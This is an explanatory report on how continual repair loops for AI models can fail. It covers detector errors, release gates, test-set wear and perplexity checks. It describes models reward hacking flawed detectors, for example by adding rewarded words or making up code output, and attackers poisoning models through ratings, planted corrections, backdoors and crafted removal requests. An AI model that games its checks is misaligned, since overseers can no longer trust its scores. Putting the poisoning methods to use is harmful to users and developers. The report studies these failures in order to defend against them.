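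Smaller mistakes scattered through the data did more damage than reversing whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed verdicts on individual programs, and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results. With correct verdicts, the score at that point was 0.884. The difference may arise because a scattered mistake can rank a bad program above good ones in the same group. However, the team trained only two models for each scattered pattern.

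Gupta and Joshi found other limits to this tolerance. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with 40% of the questions' rewards reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though the catch rate was 40 points above the false-alarm rate. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting. Random mistakes are often tolerable, but a developer can't assume that longer training will always make up for them.

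A real detector's errors can also be worse than random noise. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 30-billion-parameter model that judged whether each test would pass, Qwen3 8B reached a peak score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so false alarms probably weren't the main problem. The pattern is consistent with the model exploiting wrong results the judge failed to catch, but the team trained only once with each judge and didn't establish what the model had learned.

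### Mistakes the model can learn to use

The threshold calculation assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of passing. If bad answers with a certain feature pass more often, the model can learn to produce that feature, and the catch rate will fall during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on sums of long decimal numbers. Their detector passed correct answers, but also any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to start with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, so accuracy rose but levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", they learned to write code and make up its result. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 85.6% with a correct detector, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6%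 with "python".

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on whether answers containing the rewarded phrase were normally better or worse than the model's other answers. Rewarding a common phrase that went with worse answers led to collapse, while rewarding a common phrase that went with better answers led to a plateau, because once every answer contained the phrase, every answer passed and the model had nothing more to learn from. A rare phrase that went with worse answers usually disappeared before the model could exploit it.

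The detector's starting error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the result. In another test, the detector passed wrong answers that were slightly above or below the right one, and accuracy plateaued. When the team had it pass wrong answers on only one side, the detector made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because training kept pushing their estimates in one direction.

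False alarms with a clear pattern did less damage to accuracy, because the models learned to avoid triggering them. In an extreme test, the detector rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that got its answers past the language checker. Both then got better at arithmetic. But answering English questions in Chinese is a new fault, which an accuracy score wouldn't show. If a safety detector always flags correct warnings about overdose, a model could learn to leave them out.

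Gupta and Joshi's cases include detectors that nobody had deliberately broken. One AI judge tended to approve answers that opened like an explanation, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". Cursor's discarded tool calls were a similar gap in a live product. By contrast, when faulty unit tests passed some wrong programs in a way the model couldn't exploit, training scores rose by 8.4 points but accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

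A detector's mistakes can also change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest. Gupta and Joshi didn't train a model against the judge, so their results aren't direct evidence of what happens in a loop. But a developer who measured the detector only at the start could miss a large change in *C* − *F*.

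Occasional correct verdicts can help. When Egashira and colleagues used a fully correct detector in one training step out of ten, the runs that had reached a plateau mostly recovered. They had to use it in every second step to prevent a collapse. The models usually kept producing the rewarded word but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain mathematically why outside checks are necessary. Wrong answers that pass contribute to training in proportion to their share of all passing answers, so once they become common, training can favour them more strongly. The detector's verdicts can't show which passing answers are wrong, so the researchers had auditors supply the true verdict for some of those answers and used these verdicts to correct the direction of training. In a test on a language model, this reversed a decline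 in correctness that had occurred while the detector's scores rose.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most used maths problems, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Exceptions that nobody removes

A developer who receives too many false alarms can also change the detector. For example, they might exempt messages about overdose that also mention liver damage. Such exceptions can accumulate, even though each may be sensible on its own.

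Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied how exceptions accumulate in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. In one case, a rule for detecting deleted security tasks raised an alert whenever Windows Defender upgraded itself, so the maintainer excluded the type of account that performs upgrades. Over nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 broader. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force three years after they are added.

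One suggested reason exceptions persist is that maintainers usually review a rule because it has raised an alert, and an exception stops those alerts. A rule's importance didn't seem to matter either, since exceptions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against a particular attack technique as on rules with backups.

The study covers security rules, not AI detectors, and one person checked the sample used to validate the counting method. But the same process could happen to a detector in a repair loop. An exception lowers the false-alarm rate, which helps in the settling-point calculation, but it also makes the detector miss every bad output that meets the exception's terms. Under reinforcement learning, the model can learn to meet those terms, as with "Certainly". If the detector ignores any answer that contains "ask your doctor", a model can pass by adding those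 words to an answer that gives the wrong dose.

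## How can a developer tell whether an update made the model worse?

A developer can't judge a repair loop by its own detector, because the detector doesn't count the errors it misses. In one experiment, the detector put the error rate at about 3% while the true rate reached 32%. The developer needs labels from another source, such as people who check a random sample of unflagged outputs, and tests that the loop never trains on. Even good tests can fail over a long series of updates, because small losses add up and a test set becomes less reliable each time the developer acts on its results.

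### A steady 3% on the dashboard

The clearest measurement comes from the maths loop that Rajput and colleagues described in August 2026, in a study of a way to save money. When the judge rejects an answer from the cheap "student" model, a larger "teacher" model supplies the correction. As the student learns from these corrections, it should need the teacher less often.

In the main run, the student was Qwen2.5-7B, the judge was GPT-4o mini, and the questions were school maths problems from GSM8K. In each round, the team retrained the student from its original weights on all the corrections so far. They then made two estimates of the error rate in the answers users would receive, one from the judge's verdicts and one from the known right answers.

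The judge's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. When the team left the student untrained, the true rate stayed near 13%. Training on corrections had therefore made the service worse, and no measure calculated from the judge's verdicts showed the decline.

The estimate stayed flat because every delivered answer had either already passed the judge or come from the teacher, and the same judge mostly approved those answers when it evaluated them again.

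This was a single training run, so the round-to-round results might differ in another run. But the gap between the two error rates was at least 11 percentage points throughout, which Rajput and colleagues consider far too large for such variation to explain. They also tried three teachers, and the student got worse with all of them. They suggest that the rejected questions were the hardest and that the teachers' answers differed in style from the student's, which eventually broke the format of the student's answers. Each round started from the original weights, so the damage came from the training data, not from accumulated weight changes.

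### Why missed errors remain

The judge missed a larger share of the student's mistakes as the student improved. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the miss rate was 0.12 for a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.55 for one with 14 billion. The rates for the three largest students, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to rank. Rajput and colleagues explain that a stronger model makes subtler mistakes, which are harder for the same judge to spot.

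The judge's miss rate can rise without users receiving more wrong answers. If a weak model is wrong half the time and the judge misses 12% of its errors, 6% of all its answers are undetected errors. If a stronger model is wrong 10% of the time and the judge misses 55% of its errors, the share is slightly lower, at 5.5%. But the judge's figures leave out more than half of the stronger model's errors.

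A better judge misses fewer wrong answers but costs more. On harder maths problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 cut the miss rate for the 7-billion-parameter student from 0.42 to 0.05. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers, although only 39% were wrong. These figures imply that it rejected about one correct answer in seven. The teacher then had to answer nearly half the questions, which removed much of the saving the system was meant to provide.

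Rajput and colleagues also argue that the starting conditions limit how many errors remain. If *q*₀ is the initial share of wrong answers and *β*₀ is the initial miss rate, the wrong answers fall into two groups:

- **Caught errors:** *q*₀(1 − *β*₀)
- **Missed errors:** *q*₀*β*₀

The loop trains only on caught errors. Even if it eliminates all of them, the missed errors remain, so the final error rate is about *q*₀*β*₀. If the model starts with 20% wrong answers and the judge misses half of them, that is 10%. Training on caught errors may also fix some missed ones, so the team treats *q*₀*β*₀ as an upper limit.

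The limit holds only if the questions and the judge's weaknesses stay the same and training doesn't create new errors. In the main run, training did create new errors and more than doubled the student's true error rate. No real loop in the study improved its student, so the team could test the limit only in a synthetic study.

That study used a simple classifier that sorted points into ten classes and a judge that approved everything in one region. At the start, 43.8% of the classifier's answers were wrong and the judge missed 76.4% of those errors, which gives a limit of 33.4%. After training, 24.9% of the delivered answers were wrong, while the judge's estimate was 4.6%. When the loop also used accepted answers as examples of correct ones, the final error rate was 29.6%, because some missed errors had become training examples. The team built the judge with this permanent gap, so some errors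 were almost certain to remain. The study supports the reasoning but doesn't show how large the remaining error would be in a language model.

Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection, so a miss rate measured at the start may soon be out of date.

### Checking what nobody flagged

A developer can find errors that the detector missed by labeling a random sample of the outputs it passed. Rajput and colleagues say a small, regular audit of this kind is the only way to reveal the problem.

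A small audit is enough to detect missed errors when they are common. If reviewers check 1,000 unflagged answers and find 140 wrong, the estimated error rate is 14%, with a margin of error of about 2 points, which is precise enough to rule out a rate as low as 3%.

Reviewers must check far more outputs to detect rare errors. In the earlier example of a million outputs, the detector let through 100 bad outputs among 989,110 unflagged ones, or about one in 9,900. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged outputs would have only a 10% chance of finding one. If reviewers found none, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.3%, which is 30 times the true rate. They would have to check about 30,000 outputs to expect to find three bad ones.

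The developer could instead check more of the outputs that are most likely to be wrong, such as those where the detector's confidence was lowest. Rajput and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. The developer would still need some purely random checks, because a detector can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

Audits are better at measuring errors than at fixing them. In the synthetic study, auditing a random 40% of outputs and training on the errors found lowered the final error rate only from about 25% to 22%, because most of the audited outputs were ones the judge could already assess. Using four judges with different weaknesses, and rejecting any answer that at least one of them flagged, lowered the error rate to 14%. Real judges often share weaknesses, so a second AI judge is a poor substitute for a human auditor or a known correct answer.

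### A release gate with two conditions

Audits find faults only after release, so the developer also needs a good release gate. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated a gate for a credit-checking system and measured what happened without it. The system edits the instructions and rules in the software around a model, not its weights, but a developer could apply the same kind of gate to a new checkpoint.

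The simulated system screens people and companies, and either flags or clears each case. Partway through, the regulator changes how it interprets a rule, and the system starts flagging many cases that are now acceptable. An automated search then proposes changes to fix this.

Analysts review every flagged case but audit only 5% of the cleared ones. They therefore discover all the false alarms but only about one miss in 20. A system that flags less will look better on this evidence even if it lets through cases it should have stopped.

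The gate tests each proposed change on past cases, relabelled under the new interpretation. The change must meet two conditions:

1. It must reduce the type of error it was meant to fix by more than chance would explain. If the change corrects *b* of the *n* relevant cases and spoils *c*, the improvement is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above zero.
2. It must spoil no more than 0.5% of all the past cases that the current version gets right.

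One rejected change shows why the second condition matters. The change, found by the search, stopped the system from flagging people on the basis of a formal designation, which is one of five kinds of match that the screen looks for. Among 4,561 cases that the system should have cleared, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 points, so it met the first condition. But it also made the system get 864 of the 6,696 cases that the current version got right (12.9%) wrong, so the gate rejected it.

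The search later found the right repair, a new interpretation that applied the ownership threshold to a person's effective stake, which is the product of the stakes along a chain of companies. Someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20% in the second. This change reduced false alarms by 26.3 points and turned only 0.31% of the correct cases into errors.

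Across 90 simulated runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes. None of the accepted changes increased errors on a set of past cases that the gate never used. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler rule that accepted any change that reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 cases. This rule accepted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the final system missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In the worst setting, it missed 79.7% of them on average, while its false-alarm rate was only 2.0%.

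The comparison is good evidence that it is dangerous to accept updates based on visible errors alone. The gate's perfect record is weaker evidence that the gate works, as Akhtyamov acknowledges, because the cases used to check it came from the same period and followed the same rule as the gate's own test cases. The experiment also used simple programs in place of the language model and the search that would propose changes. An edit to a real model's weights could have side effects that no past case would reveal.

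The gate also rejected correct repairs. When the new interpretation affected many cases, random errors made the correct repair appear to spoil more than 0.5% of them. The gate rejected that repair 24 times, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. With a tolerance of 1%, the system recovered in all ten runs, and the gate still accepted no harmful changes.

Outdated labels caused even more trouble. When Akhtyamov did not relabel the past cases to match the new interpretation, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly right. A developer who keeps a test set for years has to check that its answers are still correct.

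### Small losses, many times a year

A gate has to tolerate small losses, because random variation makes some answers worse after almost any update. No run with Akhtyamov's gate accepted more than four changes, so these losses had few chances to add up, but they have many more in a fast repair loop.

A loop that released an update every five hours, the length of Cursor's cycle, would make 24 × 365 / 5 = 1,752 updates a year. Suppose its gate accepts any checkpoint that keeps at least 99.9% of the previous one's score. If every update lost the full 0.1%, the share of the original score left after a year would be:

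0.999¹⁷⁵² ≈ 0.17

The model would keep only about 17% of its original score, even though every update had passed the gate. It would lose half its score in 144 days. This is the worst case the gate allows, not a forecast, because some updates would improve the model.

The gate would also have difficulty detecting each loss. If the model scores 80%, a loss of 0.1% of that score is 0.08 percentage points. Suppose the old and new versions differ on 2% of questions, with one right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference in their scores is then about √(0.02/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. The test would need about 125,000 questions for a loss of 0.08 points to equal two standard errors.

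The developer should therefore also compare each new checkpoint with a fixed baseline, such as the version that first passed a full set of tests. After 50 updates at the maximum loss, the score would fall from 80% to 76.1%, a drop that a 1,000-question test could detect. If the developer allowed a total loss of 2% from the baseline, the gate would stop the series after 20 updates.

Medical researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It can occur when they test each new drug only against the last approved one and accept it if it isn't much worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem in diagnostic software. The simulation measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The approval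 rule allowed either score to fall by up to 5 points if the other improved.

In one simulation, each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised another by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each update looked like an acceptable trade on its own, but every two updates left both scores 1.25 points lower. An approval gate that compared each version only with the last approved one consistently let both scores decline. Gates that compared it with every previously approved version limited the decline.

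Once a model has improved, a gate that compares updates only with the original version can accept one that loses most of the gains. This gate performed worst in a second simulation, where the proposed updates first improved steadily, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The gate that compared updates with the last approved version performed best on average in this simulation, because its tests were less strict and accepted good updates sooner. A developer can get much of the benefit of both comparisons by checking each checkpoint against the original and the best version so far, separately on each score that matters.

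### How a test set wears out

A fixed baseline is easiest to use with a fixed set of test questions, but the test becomes less reliable as the developer reuses it. The most obvious problem is training on the test. If an update fails a question about paracetamol and the developer adds a similar question to the training data, the model may pass after the next update without having learned anything more general. The developer should therefore keep the test questions and close variations of them out of the training data.

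Test results can still influence later updates. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who learned only whether each update had passed. The initial model was the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and, whenever one passed, pushed further in the same direction.

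The gate allowed a 10% chance of error on each test, but it accepted at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations. Its tests also indicated that performance had risen by at least 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Adjusting the gate for the whole series of tests kept the chance of accepting any worse model within the intended 10%.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three ways in which a gate can accept a bad update:

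- **Choosing the best of several candidates** favours those that were lucky on the test.
- **Testing many times** gives chance more opportunities. If each test has a 5% error rate, 50 independent tests of useless updates will pass at least one of them 92% of the time.
- **Learning from earlier results** fits later updates to the particular questions in the test.

The first two would occur even with new questions every time. The third comes from reusing the test.

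Their method, REUSE, tells the system that proposes updates only which candidate passed, if any. It also divides one overall allowance for error among all the comparisons that could arise from different sequences of passes and failures. With an allowance of *α*, *K* candidates in each round and *p* updates accepted so far, each comparison in round *t* gets:

*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1)(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p*+1)]

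C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways *p* acceptances could have been spread over the earlier rounds. The allowance shrinks quickly, so later updates need stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues estimate the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect as √(2*d* ln(2/*δ*)/*n*), where *d* is the share of questions on which the two versions differ. With *n* = 10,000 questions, one candidate per round, *d* = 5% and *α* = 5%, an update must improve the score by about 0.7 points in the first round and by about 1.9 points in round 100, after five acceptances.

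Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that classified forest types. A language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds, and the team ran the experiment 30 times. They used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. The table shows the total number of accepted changes that were not real improvements across all 30 runs, and the average true gain in accuracy at the end.

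| Rule for accepting changes | False acceptances, 2,000 test examples | True gain (points) | False acceptances, 10,000 test examples | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best candidate | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Divide 5% equally among all possible tests | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

When the program kept whichever candidate scored best, making the test five times larger barely reduced false acceptances. But that rule ended with as large a true gain as REUSE, so most of its mistakes must have been small or offset by later updates. Dividing the allowance equally also avoided false acceptances, although it doesn't account for what the system learns from earlier results. The experiment therefore supports strict testing but doesn't show that this third problem did much harm.

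Reusing a test set often does less damage in practice than theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. A new agent given only the training data and a 32-token summary of a successful strategy also largely matched the original result. A summary that short can't contain much information about individual test questions.

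When the researchers instead gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the test score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A repair loop could fall between these two cases. Its developer may be acting in good faith, but thousands of separate corrections don't fit into a 32-token summary, so they shouldn't count on the same protection.

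REUSE also has a drawback for repair loops, because it accepts only updates that improve the overall score. A repair to one dangerous answer might leave that score unchanged, and REUSE would then reject it. Sun and colleagues leave controlling other measures, such as safety, to future work. For now, a developer can use one test set for routine decisions and reserve a second for occasional checks. Regular audits can supply new questions for both.

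### Perplexity as a cheap alarm

Running every test after every edit takes a lot of time and computing power, so Yang and colleagues proposed perplexity as a quick first check. To calculate it, the developer runs the model on ordinary text, averages −log *p* over the words, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct next word, and raises *e* to that average. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

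In tests that measured perplexity on as few as 50 sentences, models with higher perplexity generally did worse on other tasks. Perplexity also revealed damage that a locality test missed. After one edit to GPT-2 XL, the model had a perfect locality score but a perplexity of 6,275, and it scored close to chance on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Another edit scored zero on locality but left perplexity at 68 and did little harm to reasoning. The locality test had sampled too few questions to be reliable.

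In a repair loop, the developer should compare the model's perplexity with its own baseline, because the collapse threshold of 1,000 that Yang and colleagues used is too high to catch some serious damage. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5. The model had become seriously worse, but its perplexity was still far below 1,000.

Perplexity can't show what kind of damage has occurred. Anand measured perplexity after 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B using several editing methods. The last column of the table shows how often the model answered correctly when it had a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one to choose from.

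| Editing method | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Correct with conflicting documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 60.5 | 45.4 |
| Cautious fine-tuning of added weights | 29.0 | 62.8 | 47.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 30.7 | 27.5 | 2.9 |

The last two models had nearly the same perplexity, but one kept its MMLU score while the other's fell to about the level of guessing. With MEMIT, perplexity rose only slightly even though the model became much worse at choosing between documents. All the edits still worked, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage.

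Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that the less accurate of two models can have the better (lower) perplexity, because perplexity also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose model A is right on 90% of questions, and gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on those but only 0.1% on the rest. Model B is right on 80%, and gives the correct answer a probability of 70% on those and 30% on the rest. Model A is more accurate, but its perplexity is 2.0, which is worse than model B's 1.7.

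A sharp rise in perplexity is a good reason to stop a release and investigate, but steady perplexity isn't enough to approve one, because a model can become more flattering or refuse more requests with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text.

### Releasing to a few users first

Tests before release cover only the prompts that someone thought to include. A developer can look for other faults through a staged release, which starts with an A/B test on a small share of users. The comparison also needs independent labels, because approval ratings can favour a faulty model, as they did in OpenAI's trial of the GPT‑4o update.

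The number of outputs reviewers must label depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose 1% of the old version's outputs are bad. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would have to label about 2,300 outputs from each version. For a rise to 1.2%, they would have to label about 43,000 from each.

At one minute per output, even the smaller comparison would take 77 hours of work, so finishing it within a five-hour cycle would require about 15 reviewers. A developer with fewer reviewers could release frequent updates to a small group of users and send one to all users only after a slower audit.

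If the new version is worse, the developer can roll back to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4o. It helps to decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, so nobody has to argue about it while users are getting bad answers.

Rollback also removes any good repairs made since the earlier checkpoint. It works better for a sudden fault than for a slow decline. If a model loses 0.1% of its score with each of 1,000 updates, going back one update recovers almost nothing. The developer would have to return to a much older checkpoint that still compared well with the fixed baseline, then decide which of the later repairs to redo.

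## How can an attacker provoke harmful edits?

A repair loop changes a model partly in response to what users submit, so a dishonest user can try to steer the changes. In experiments, people planted false claims and insecure coding patterns in small language models just by writing prompts and rating the answers. In other experiments, crafted removal requests ruined image classifiers. Spammers have also attacked Gmail's filter through its feedback system. Developers have several defences, but an attacker with many accounts or enough patience can get past most of them.

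An attacker's options depend on what the service accepts from users. A rating only lets them reward or punish text the model wrote. An error report may also let them supply the "correct" answer, and so write part of the training data. A removal request lets them choose what the developer erases, and in some systems the requester also supplies the examples used for the removal.

### Ratings from an ordinary user

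*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who can prompt a model and rate its answers, but can't write those answers or access the model's training data or weights. The attacker prompts the model until it produces a false statement, then gives that answer a thumbs-up. If the developer trains on the rating, the model may become more likely to make the statement to all users.

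The team mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen2.5-7B. The training set contained 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, and penalizes moving far from the original model.

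To find the upper limit of the damage, the team first put false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short version of the MMLU exam, hardly changed (63.2% before, 62.9% after).

An attacker who could only prompt the model and rate its responses had less success. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer after training on the same mix of 200 poisoned and 1,800 ordinary examples.

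| What the attacker planted | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

In free-form answers, the model reverted to what it had learned earlier, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. The false claims appeared only in a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and in just 16% of answers.

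Insecure code was the exception. In most of its open-ended solutions, the model showed the planted habit of skipping the check that confirms a website's identity. It already knew how to write such code, so the ratings only had to change its preference. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing behaviour is easier than replacing a fact. That makes ratings a greater threat to behaviour than to knowledge, since a model already knows how to flatter, refuse or take shortcuts.

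A second experiment found a similar gap between what a model prefers and what it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the training pairs taught two models to criticise AI whenever a certain kind of text appeared in the prompt. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of those pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. Multiple-choice results can therefore exaggerate how often users would see the attack's effects.

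The training method matters too. When Hillel's team switched from KTO to DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the figures for the invented animal were about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These are much lower than with KTO, although the team calls the two methods' results comparable.

The experiments used simulated feedback, without the private safeguards a company might have. A stronger model may still produce false answers for the attacker to reward. GPT-5 produced the planted statements in 43% of trials, but the team didn't train it on any ratings. The experiments also tested single rounds of training, while in a repair loop the attacker could try again after every release.

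### Does a large user base dilute the attack?

A few hundred dishonest ratings may still affect a model when mixed with millions of honest ones. Using the false financial news, Hillel and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and ordinary examples separately and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One hundred of them had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when the team added 10,000 ordinary examples.

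The team's explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects pushes it in unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel the attack. This resembles the account of accumulated noise in weight edits. The team also cites a 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

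If this holds at larger scales, an attacker needs no more poisoned examples against a popular service than against a small one. But the most diluted test had one poisoned example for every 100 ordinary ones, and a large service could have one for every million.

The effect of an attack also depends on how many poisoned ratings reach training. Suppose a developer receives 10 million ratings and trains on a random 10,000. An attacker who submits 100 poisoned ratings would get 0.1 into the training set on average, and would need to submit 100,000 to average 100. Random sampling therefore gives a large service real protection. A repair loop that acts on every flag lacks that protection, as does a developer who deliberately collects all the feedback on a rare subject.

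Later training can also weaken an attack. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied false recommendations planted in public web discussions that became part of a model's original training data. The effect was initially about the same at every model size tested. After further training to follow instructions, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Poisoned feedback usually enters later than poisoned web data, so there may be no further training to weaken it before release.

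### When the attacker writes the correction

An error report can influence an edit more than a rating can if the user also supplies a replacement answer. Suppose an attacker flags the health assistant's correct limit of 4 grams of paracetamol and "corrects" it to 6. If the developer edits the model after every report, this one false report may be enough to make the model give the wrong limit. The detector mistakes considered earlier were spread over many subjects, but an attacker can aim every false alarm at one subject while hardly changing the average error rate.

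*FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this threat in code generators. These systems learn from whether a programmer accepts a suggestion and how they rewrite it. The team identified seven components that can learn from such feedback, including input filters, stored answers and the program that ranks suggestions, as well as the model. An attacker could open accounts, agree to share data and then rewrite good suggestions into harmful ones.

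To test this, the team built a code-completion system from published parts and trained it continually on user feedback. A few crafted corrections planted backdoors that made it suggest vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious software libraries. Some companies discard feedback that contains syntax errors, but harmful code can have valid syntax. The existing defences the team examined were ineffective.

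The team also attacked a system that used GPT-3.5 and never changed its weights. Instead, the system stored users' corrections and added relevant ones to later prompts as examples. Poisoned corrections made it recommend dangerous commands and harmful web addresses. A false correction can therefore reach other users without any change to the weights, although the developer can delete it once someone finds it.

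Sun and colleagues point out that attackers can check each new version of the model to see whether an attack worked, then adjust the attack and try again. Frequent updates make this easier.

An attacker can also target the detector. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of the data for a safety classifier that retrains on newly flagged inputs could make it reject up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless prompt. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed the same weakness in the SpamBayes spam filter. An attacker who controlled 1% of its training messages could make the filter useless, or stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

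### Removal requests as a weapon

Unlearning usually assumes that the model has learned the data it is supposed to forget. If it hasn't, a removal can do a lot of damage for no benefit. Gradient ascent pushes hardest against unlikely text, so a request to erase something the model never learned has a strong effect from the first step. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that even honest requests can harm a model this way when they don't match what it knows.

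An attacker can design a request to forget data so that it causes as much harm as possible. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, called this harm "over-unlearning". Their attacker had contributed some of the images used to train a classifier and could see the probabilities it gave for any image, but not its weights or training procedure. The attacker slightly altered these images before asking the service to forget them, so that the removal would also erase information the classifier needed for other images.

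On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, removing 400 unaltered aeroplane images lowered the classifier's accuracy on aeroplanes from 87.8% to 81.7%. Removing altered versions of those images lowered it to about 29.5%, and removing 2,000 altered images lowered it to about 2%. The attacker could also influence which wrong label the classifier gave. In one test with 2,000 images, the classifier labelled 378 aeroplanes as cats, compared with 5 when the removed images were unaltered.

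Most of the harm was in one category. Accuracy across all ten categories fell to 73.5% with 400 altered images, compared with 79.3% after an honest removal. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the overall loss was less than 1 percentage point. A developer who checked only the overall score could easily miss such an attack.

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an attacker who knew more and did much greater damage. In the main test, this attacker had the model's weights and some of its training data, and knew that the removal method was gradient ascent. A request to remove at most 100 altered images reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

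The team then took away the attacker's access to the weights. Its summary gives accuracies of 8.5% and 1.3% for this test, but the detailed CIFAR-10 results show accuracy falling by at most 38 points, which would leave it at around 50%. The attacker could still measure how well the model would perform after each trial removal, which a real service would be unwise to reveal.

The attack worked without some of the other assumptions. It still lowered accuracy by about 90 points when the attacker guessed the wrong variant of gradient ascent. Altered images designed on the attacker's own model also worked on a different model, though less reliably. Ten such images lowered accuracy by 48 points on average, while 100 lowered it by less than 4.

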